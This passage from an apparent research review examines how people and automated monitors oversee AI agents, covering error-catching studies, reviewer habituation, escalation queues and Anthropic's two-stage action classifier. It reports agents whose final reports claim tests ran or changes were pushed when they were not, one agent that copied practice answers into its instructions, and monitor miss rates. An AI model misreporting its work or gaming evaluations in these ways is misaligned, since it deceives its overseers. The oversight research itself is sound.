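| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

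The researchers report these differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of the spread among individual results), with a correction for small samples. Finding an error took 41 seconds less on average with the new display, and individual times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so *g* is −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, there is about a 68% chance that a person who finds an error with the new display will be faster than a person who finds one with the ordinary display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

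The effect on accuracy was small (*g* = 0.18). Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 correct judgements to 37. Both extra correct judgements came from accepting correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. People caught 54% of the wrong answers with either display.

People's confidence when they missed an error rose much more (*g* = 0.85). With the new display, people who missed an error were on average more confident than people who found one.

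The links probably saved time because participants no longer had to search a long trace for the passage they needed. The green ticks may explain the confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the requirements and marks by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met received a green tick. They suggest that such ticks may have reassured people, though the study did not test this separately. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, while the error lay elsewhere in the process.

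All of these effects are uncertain because the sample was only 12. The 95% interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no saving. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. The interval for confidence when errors were missed runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and only just excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence are also probably too narrow, because the calculations treat several judgements by one person as though they came from different people.

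Studies of this size can show that capable people miss certain kinds of mistake, and the participants' explanations can suggest why, but the studies cannot reliably estimate a catch rate or rank similar displays. The 54% may also be too high for everyday use, because many participants used their web access to redo the task themselves. Several said they would not do this in ordinary life, especially when little was at stake.

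### Mistakes that pass the tests

Programmers can run an agent's work and see what it does, which gives them an advantage over someone checking an aquarium price. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how much this helps. Each of its 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automated checks supplied with the task. In the remaining two, the code failed those checks and a comment pointed to the problem.

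Participants had to deal with the visible failures because they could not move on until the checks passed. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, while only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes.

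The programmers' confidence was almost no guide to whether their work was right. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%). The average rating for each of the six tasks fell between 3.8 and 4.5, although catch rates ranged from 8% to 75%.

The researchers traced each silent defect through the steps a person normally needs to take to find and fix it:

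| Step reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the first and second rows. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Some participants asked the agent to write the tests and then ran them without knowing which requirements they covered.

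The billing program had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the faulty version ignored refunds too. It would still pass a test with a cancelled charge, even though that test is relevant to the task. To reveal the fault, a programmer could enter a charge and an equal refund for the same customer and check that the total is zero. But the programmer would first have to suspect that refunds might be handled wrongly, before seeing any sign of it.

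Having the evidence was not always enough. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect and did not see what it meant.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have caught the rest. Participants also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Those with more Python skill resolved more of their silent defects (57% for the seven advanced programmers against 17% for the six beginners). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

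After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second half they resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first, though their confidence barely changed. They were no more likely to check, but more of their checks addressed the task's particular risks, and they were better at recognising what the results meant. Learning about their own misses may have caused the improvement, but everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of it.

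These were short exercises with defects that the researchers had planted, and results varied so much between tasks that six other defects would have produced a figure other than 39%. The sequence of failures is likely to carry over better than the rate. It resembles the browser agent case, where people checked the sums but accepted the price used in them.

### What the agent's own summary leaves out

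People who give an agent a task and come back later usually read its final report first. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these reports with what the agents had done, using 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents on their own projects. From each session, they took the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final report, where these existed.

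A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the claims referred to about 9% of the actions. Much of this gap arises because the reports are short and the method matches each claim to at most one action. For example, "fixed the failing tests" counts as one action even if it took twenty. The method also gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20 out of 1. The report's length limits this score too, because the model was instructed not to guess at steps the report did not imply.

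The problem with the reports is more what they claim than how short they are. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed, and the log did not always contain the action needed to establish them. One report included the claim that all tests passed, but the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another included the claim that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contains no such command. Reviewers can catch these errors only by checking for missing actions, which is harder than noticing bad ones.

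How common such claims are remains unknown. An automated check labelled 35% of all claims as unsupported, but when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged 99 of the claims by hand, their verdicts matched the check's only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The check mostly erred in the agents' favour. The two researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the 35%.

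Plans are also an unreliable guide. Agents abandoned about 28% of the steps they had announced, and the further a run departed from its plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the run. That would be a serious problem for a reviewer who had approved the plan and found the report consistent with it. But part of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined. When every planned step appears in the log in the right order, the log must contain anything the report shares with the plan, so the report cannot score as closer to the plan than to the log. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that reports drift.

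Reports that leave out many actions are not a useful warning sign either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review software should link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and mark claims that have no such action. With these marks, reviewers would know where to look for the tests that never ran without having to read the whole log.

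### Displays that make a trace easier to search

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built *AgentGUI*, an interface that makes it much quicker to find things in a trace. It separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and terminal output, and shows how long each part of the run took. Eight people answered questions about recorded runs, using AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80% with the dashboard. They also reported less mental effort and frustration with AgentGUI. Part of the gain in accuracy is due to one very low score of 50% with the dashboard.

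These questions asked participants to find information, such as which files the agent had produced or how it had spent its time, but not to judge the run. One of the recorded runs would have been a good test of their judgement. The agent had to improve the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. It copied answers from the practice questions into the instructions, which the task forbade. The model then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A person could use AgentGUI to find the final instructions quickly and still not realise that the agent had cheated.

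*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a display for coding agents that draws a run as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. In interviews before it was built, 12 regular users of coding agents questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and asked for evidence of what the agent had done. Twenty people then answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, with half the excerpts shown in VibeTrace and half as ordinary terminal logs. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Accuracy was 95% with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs, and the average time was 44 seconds with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the logs.

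This is good evidence that the diagram helps people diagnose a failure they already know about. It doesn't show that the diagram helps them find unknown mistakes, because anyone asked where an error is already knows there is one. Red marks also help only when an action fails outright. If an agent estimated a ticket price or wrote a billing function that ignores refunds, the software would count the action as a success and not mark it red. In a separate trial, eight experienced users gave VibeTrace 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which measures how easy they found it to use, not how many errors they caught.

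| Display | Participants | What they had to do | Accuracy | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked specification (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 | Judge whether a result was correct | 73% to 77% | 233 s to 221 s |
| AgentGUI (Zhao and colleagues) | 8 | Look up facts about a run | 80% to 93% | 145 s to 90 s |
| VibeTrace (Yan and colleagues) | 20 | Explain a run or locate and diagnose an error | 76% to 95% | 100 s to 44 s |

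All three studies measured accuracy and speed, but only the first measured whether people could tell good work from bad, and it found the smallest gains. The tasks and comparison displays differ too much to rank the products from this table, but the results suggest that better navigation helps most when people already know what they are looking for.

### Software that points to the decisions worth checking

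A language model can also read the trace first and flag decisions for the user to look at. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to measure how well models do this. It has three parts, each with 100 examples. In one, the model must find behaviour in a software project that the written requirements don't specify. In another, it must find five places where the code departs from its documentation although the existing tests still pass. The third uses real sessions with coding agents, each cut off just before the user objected to something. The model must name the decision the user should check and cite the evidence for it.

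The researchers tested eight models, first with the raw material and then with the same material arranged by a program. For the recorded sessions, the program groups each request with the actions and replies that followed from it. The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases with the raw sessions and 37% to 61% with the arranged ones, and all eight improved. The arrangement also helped every model locate the changed code in the second part.

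Models also did worse on longer sessions. Averaged over three models, the share of raw sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. When the researchers examined these models' failures on the arranged sessions, they found that the input had always included the relevant evidence. The models had failed to recognise what it showed, like the programmers who ran a revealing test and did not recognise the result.

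Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five tasks with and without it. In one, Codex had to speed up a program and confirm that its connection to an outside service still worked. Without the extra review, Codex reported that the connection had passed all four checks. With the review, it found that the checks had reused a stored response and never contacted the service, and it told the user that the live connection remained unverified. A person reading the first report would have had little reason to question it. However, the researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without, on problems they had chosen in advance, and they did not test whether a user would act on the warning.

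A monitor that flags too many decisions leaves the reader to work out which ones matter. Three models reviewed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. With the arranged material, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the first group but also 84% of the second, so its warnings did little to distinguish the two. GLM-5.3 wrongly flagged only 16% of the second group, but it caught just 54% of the first.

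## What happens to review as the workload grows?

Most of the studies described so far observed people for a single session. In organisations that use agents every day, the same people review the agents' work for months, often in growing amounts, and their reviewing habits may change over that time. GitHub is a good place to look for such changes because it keeps a dated record of every code review.

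In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used these records to test whether people approve agents' code more readily as they review more of it. Their data cover pull requests that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to popular public projects over seven months of 2025. The researchers limited the analysis to the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

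### The same reviewers, early and late

To check whether individual reviewers became more lenient over time, Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in date order, split them in half, and calculated the share of approvals in each half. Comparing all the reviews from January with all those from July would not have shown whether people had become more lenient or more lenient people had joined.

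Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each reviewer's work to 36.8% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in their second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so one extra approval in either half changes that half's approval rate by about 12 points. This makes individual changes noisy, but chance is very unlikely to explain the shift across all 400 reviewers.

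The researchers also pooled the reviews and divided them into tenths by the reviewer's experience with agents' code.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a decision. The 14.5-point rise in approvals is larger than the 6.7-point rise between halves, but it is less reliable. If the researchers ordered reviews by each person's running count, so that one person's 100th review counts as later than another's 10th, the last tenth of reviews comes only from the people who reviewed the most, and they may always have been more lenient. Comparing halves avoids this problem because the same people appear in both.

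The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours in a person's first half to 13.5 hours in the second.

The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects to see whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June they approved agents' code about 10 points more often than people's, because the approval rate for agents' code had risen and the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%.

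If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates would have risen, but the rate for human-written code fell. However, this part of the study compares monthly totals, because too few reviewers had enough data to compare each person with themselves. The rates could also have moved this way without any change in reviewers' standards if people gave more of the routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones.

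### Better agents, justified trust, backlog or habituation?

Agents may simply have written better code, since all the main ones in the study received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues found that the median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, but code can improve without pull requests getting smaller. People who reviewed several agents' work became more lenient towards Codex, Copilot and Devin by 9 to 10 points each. That suggests the reviewers changed, though it would also happen if all three agents improved. Approvals followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than they followed the date, but the two rise together for each person, so their effects are hard to separate.

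The approval rate also counts reviews, and one pull request can receive several. If a reviewer comments twice before approving, a third of the reviews are approvals, compared with half if the agent needs only one round of comments. Better code can therefore raise the rate even when the reviewer's standards stay the same.

Better instructions can also help, because reviewers who learn to direct an agent well will have better code to approve. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted 11,118 human comments on agents' pull requests from the same dataset. Of these, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check.

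Reviewers who see few mistakes also have good reason to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which one check takes 3 minutes, nine checks cover a whole draft, and an error that escapes wastes 10 hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, and skipping it wastes an average of 600 minutes multiplied by the chance of an error. Checking everything therefore saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In an experiment with these figures, a language model made fewer checks when the stated error rate was lower. People may behave differently, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Saving time on inspection is one of the main benefits of trust, so reviewers with justified trust would not necessarily inspect as closely as before, although Yu and colleagues argue that they would do so while approving more.

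A growing backlog probably explains the longer wait. The 13.5 hours include nights, meetings and the reviewer's other work, so they do not measure time spent reading. The researchers found almost no relation between how long a pull request waited and whether the reviewer approved it, even though pressure to clear the queue could produce hasty approvals.

The researchers favor habituation as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. The people whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). But approvals probably have fewer comments than other reviews, because a reviewer with no objections has little to write. The fall in comments may therefore largely reflect the rise in approvals.

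By a rough calculation, the rise in approvals could account for nearly all of the fall in comments without anyone reading less carefully. In the first tenth, 72.1% of reviews were not approvals, and the average across all reviews was 1.01 comments. If approvals never carried comments, the other reviews must have averaged 1.40. In the last tenth, only 57.6% of reviews were not approvals. If those still averaged 1.40 comments, the overall average would be 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. Approvals do carry some comments, however. If they averaged 0.3 each, the rise in approvals would account for about two thirds of the fall.

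The number of comments is a loose measure of reviewers' attention. It falls when reviewers give agents fewer instructions, and also when they focus on a change's purpose instead of its individual lines. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent.

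Yu and colleagues show convincingly that the same people came to approve agents' code more often. Habituation is a plausible reason, especially as testers in Anthropic's experiment also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but the comment counts add little evidence for it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not check whether late approvals let through more faults than early ones.

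### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The company reached the target after ten months.

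| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total pull requests more than tripled because the number of active developers also grew. The number of reviewers rose by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

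The number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, even though their share fell from 39% to 21%, because the total tripled. People at the company wrote more review overall, but not enough to keep up with the code. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Limited capacity would produce this pattern if each reviewer had time for a few careful reviews a month and dealt with the rest quickly or not at all. Habituation may have contributed, but limited capacity could explain the figures without it.

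Reviewers did not neglect AI-written code either. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones were about as likely to be reviewed by a human and drew about 9% more human comments. They took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision, but needed no more rounds of review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

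Careful review also slowed down. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the workload grew, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all the company's pull requests recovered further, but only because more of them skipped this kind of review.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately likely to submit a fix after merging AI-written code. If thinner review had let many more serious faults through, developers should have had to undo more changes, so these results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Yu and colleagues had no comparable check.

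They are weaker evidence that reduced human review did no harm. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were reading a smaller share of the code. Developers can also repair a fault without reversing anything, and some problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, may take years to appear. Automated review spread at the same time and may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. The company was also unusually well placed, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects.

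Human review has declined elsewhere too, though unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from AI developers and other large organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI received a human review, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% before agents came into use to below 30%.

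Newman and colleagues surveyed reviewers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 about how the extra work felt, and received 2,590 usable responses. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Among those who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it more draining and 53% had less patience and focus for it. Almost half (47%) said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said less often. One developer said in an interview, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to respond.

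### What a review costs

Elapsed time includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how much work a review takes. Studies in which people label agent traces give better figures. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each trace from an industrial workflow, deciding whether the agent had made something up and at which step. *MAADBench* (2026) gives figures for two other sets of traces and estimates the cost of labeling them, assuming a rate of $20 an hour.

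| Traces | Reviewing time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial workflows (*Beyond Final Answers*) | 8 to 12 minutes | not estimated |
| First set in *MAADBench* | 27.5 minutes | $9 |
| Second set in *MAADBench* | 35 minutes, plus four checks of 20 minutes each | $38 |

Most of the cost in the last row comes from checking the first person's work. The hourly rate used here is also low for a specialist. At $100 an hour, the same 115 minutes would cost about $190.

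None of these times is long enough to read a long run in full. Failed runs by the search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. That is roughly 50,000 words of ordinary English, which would take more than three hours to read. The annotators therefore started from a language model's list of suspicious passages. They checked every suggestion and could reject it, but they could easily miss a mistake that was not on the list.

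Figures for everyday review come mostly from surveys. The median respondent to a survey by Newman and colleagues reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. They estimated that this took an average of 1.6 hours a week. People recall hours imprecisely, and some of the suspicions may have been wrong.

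*The End of Code Review* (2026) estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. It argues that this is no longer worth the time because automated reviewers now find so many defects that people add too little. To test this, researchers would need to count the defects that only people catch. The stable rate of reversed changes at He and colleagues' company is consistent with the argument but does not provide that count.

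The consultancy McKinsey has estimated that human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent at a bank, compared with 20–25% for the AI model's tokens. A technology officer at the database company MongoDB relayed the estimate in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. The article gives no hours or number of cases. Oversight's share of the cost would rise if tokens became cheaper, even if people did no more oversight.

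### Why older research predicts a decline

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". People who supervise an automated process seldom do the work by hand, so they lose skill and no longer follow events closely. Yet they have to step in when the automation fails, which is when they most need that skill and awareness.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that if developers use people's approvals to train agents, and tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce more of it. The paper does not measure this effect, and much of its evidence for fading skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Still, code reviewers seem to be losing some chances to teach and learn. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 62% said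 review felt less like an opportunity for mentoring than before, and half said it had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding.

Research on vigilance, which covers a shorter period, has found that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, according to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). This finding applies better to someone who answers approval prompts for hours than to the reviewers on GitHub, who typically did 17 reviews over several months.

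People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the baggage-screening research showed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examined data from students looking for cancerous white blood cells in photographs. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Asking more people raised the miss rate slightly. If each person is more likely to miss a target than to catch it, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

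Better work by an agent can therefore make review less effective. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault and reviewers miss 40% of them, so 4 faults get through. The agent then improves until only 5 in 100 changes are faulty, but reviewers become less alert and miss 60%, so 3 get through. The product is safer even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults. But if the agent also produces twice as many changes, 6 faults get through in the time that 4 did before.

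It is unclear how far this effect applied to the reviewers on GitHub. They gave approval in fewer than half of their reviews, so changes that needed more work were not rare, although serious hidden faults may have been rare.

### Remedies that take time of their own

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, four of which deal directly with routine and lost skill:

- Rotation: reviewers move between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI.
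- Batch review: the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.
- Stating reasons: reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as which assumption their approval rests on.
- Practice without AI: people regularly do the underlying task themselves to keep the skills that review requires.

Most of these measures add work for people who already have too much. Someone with twice as many pull requests to review may answer a compulsory question with whatever text lets them move on. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and they would reserve such questions for high-stakes moments. That limits the extra work if someone can identify those moments in advance.

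A drawback of rotation is that reviewers who move to unfamiliar work have to learn its background. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 30% of respondents had done the opposite and coped with the load by reviewing a smaller part of the code, which was among the strategies rated most helpful. Reviewing related changes together, which resembles batch review, was rated the least helpful of the eight strategies, although the estimates overlap. Large batches could also worsen an existing problem, because 47% of respondents said that pull requests were already too large at least half the time.

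There is almost no evidence on whether these remedies help people catch an agent's mistakes. The YoloFS file system uses a form of batch review, but its developers did not measure how many harmful changes users caught. Rotation, stated reasons and practice without AI appear to be untested on agent review. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with second checks on reviewers who approve many changes in a row, but they tested neither.

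Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers notice. Epping and colleagues tested a related method on medical images, in a field experiment with 290 people on a labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When half of the known images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. An equivalent for agents would be to add faulty changes to the review queue more often than they really occur and promptly tell reviewers which ones they missed. This would add substantially to reviewers' workload. If a third of the cases were planted and each took 30 minutes to review, they would add 15 minutes of work for every real case.

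Other measures reduce the reviewers' work. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The target at He and colleagues' company, which counted only merged pull requests, is a clear example. In Newman and colleagues' survey, the organisational measures most often named as helpful shift work back to the author. Of those who answered, 27% included expecting authors to check their own code first in their top two, and 26% included better explanations of what a change is for. These are opinions about what helps, without a count of the faults caught.

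It was less clear that using AI to help with reviews eased the workload. Most respondents said it made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI tools.

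## Which cases should be sent to a reviewer, and in what order?

A team can usefully escalate only as many cases as its reviewers have time to check. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each agent makes 20 tool calls an hour, and software escalates 10% of the calls to a person. That makes 100 reviews an hour, and at two minutes each they would fully occupy 3.3 reviewers. This figure doesn't allow for breaks, difficult cases or hours with more escalations than usual.

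### Waiting times near full capacity

Cases do not arrive at even intervals, so a queue forms well before reviewers are fully busy. Take one reviewer who can handle 30 cases an hour. If 24 arrive in an average hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. Some cases still arrive in clusters and have to wait, and the reviewer can't use the quiet minutes before a cluster to get ahead. If arrivals and review times are random in the way that simple queueing models assume, the average wait before a review begins is

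λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours,

where λ is the number of arrivals per hour and μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle. This gives 8 minutes at 24 arrivals an hour and 38 minutes at 28.5. Arrivals have grown by less than a fifth, but the wait is nearly five times as long. At 30 an hour, the queue grows without limit.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents, applies the version of this formula for several reviewers. With four reviewers sharing the company's 100 cases an hour, the average wait is about 2 minutes. If the escalated share rises from 10% to 11.5%, the wait rises to about 11 minutes. As Besanson points out, a team therefore has to choose its escalation rule and its staffing together. Sharing one queue also shortens the wait. If each reviewer had a separate queue of 25 cases an hour, the average wait would be 10 minutes instead of 2, because a case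 could wait for one busy reviewer while another had nothing to do.

Uneven review times make the wait longer still. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI-generated work and use a formula that separates the average review time, *m*, from its variability. For one reviewer, the average wait is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*,

where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and *c*² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. In the example with one reviewer, *c*² is 1. Suppose instead that 95% of cases take 1 minute and the other 5% take 21 minutes. The average is still 2 minutes, but *c*² is now 4.75, and the wait at 24 arrivals an hour rises from 8 minutes to 23. This is a good reason to keep long traces out of the queue for quick approval prompts.

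### Where to set the threshold

The simplest escalation rules sort actions by type. In an example from Microsoft, a policy lets an agent search documents, forbids it from deleting a database, and escalates money transfers and emails. The agent may also write files, because no rule covers that action and the default is to allow it. The default therefore applies to every action that the policy's author did not think of.

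Software can also give each action a risk score and escalate those above a threshold. The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the invented figures below, 20 of the company's 1,000 calls an hour are harmful, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Scores escalated | Harmful actions escalated | Harmless actions escalated | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 500 | Reviewers needed |
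|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and above | 12 | 20 | 420 | 4,020 | 1.1 |
| 50 and above | 17 | 80 | 230 | 1,580 | 3.2 |
| 20 and above | 19 | 300 | 350 | 800 | 10.6 |

To choose a threshold, a team takes a set of actions already known to be harmful or harmless, counts the misses and false alarms at each possible threshold, weights them by how bad each kind of error is, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 catches five more harmful actions but adds 60 false alarms, or 12 per extra catch. Lowering it again to 20 adds 110 false alarms per extra catch, which is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms but not if it is as bad as 50. The team also needs enough reviewers to check everything flagged at the threshold it picks.

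Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, ran this kind of search on 125 proposed actions by coding agents, which rules and a language model had scored for risk. The penalty was 1 for a false alarm and 50 for letting a forbidden action run. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, because the scores separated safe from dangerous actions too poorly for software to decide alone. But Turan chose mostly hard cases, and two thirds of them were dangerous. On ordinary traffic, where nearly every action is harmless, the best threshold for escalation could be much higher, even with the same scores and penalties.

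The costs in the table assume that reviewers stop every harmful action they see. If they catch only a share *c*, escalating an action is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *r* is the cost of a review. With a loss of 50 and a review cost of 1, a perfect reviewer should see every action with more than a 2% chance of harm. For a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions, the threshold is 4%. Less effective reviewers should therefore receive fewer cases, which is awkward, because the cases they no longer receive are no safer. It may be better to block those actions outright or to run them somewhere they can do no damage.

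Whether a case is worth reviewing also depends on how many others are waiting. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one case delays every case behind it, so the error risk needed to trigger a review rises as the queue fills. In one of their calculations, reviewers at first check any draft with more than about an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and this threshold rises to about 33%, so reviewers skip drafts they would previously have checked. For a team of fixed size, this is the policy with the lowest cost, even when no reviewer is tired or careless. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a similar effect, with a fixed cost for each review and a delay cost that climbs faster as the queue grows.

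When reviewers fall behind, a team can slow the agents down instead of changing the risk threshold for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When a reviewer's load exceeds that maximum, the system should delay the agents, pause low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. Slowing the agents reduces output, but the threshold stays where the team set it based on risk.

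### Anthropic's two-stage check

The automated check in Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, is a filter designed with these trade-offs in mind. Most actions go ahead without a model examining them, because they only read or search files, or edit files inside the project, where the user can inspect and reverse the changes later. The check examines everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

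In the first stage, a model quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model gets the same material in a second stage and is asked to reason carefully before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a bad action is fine.

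| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

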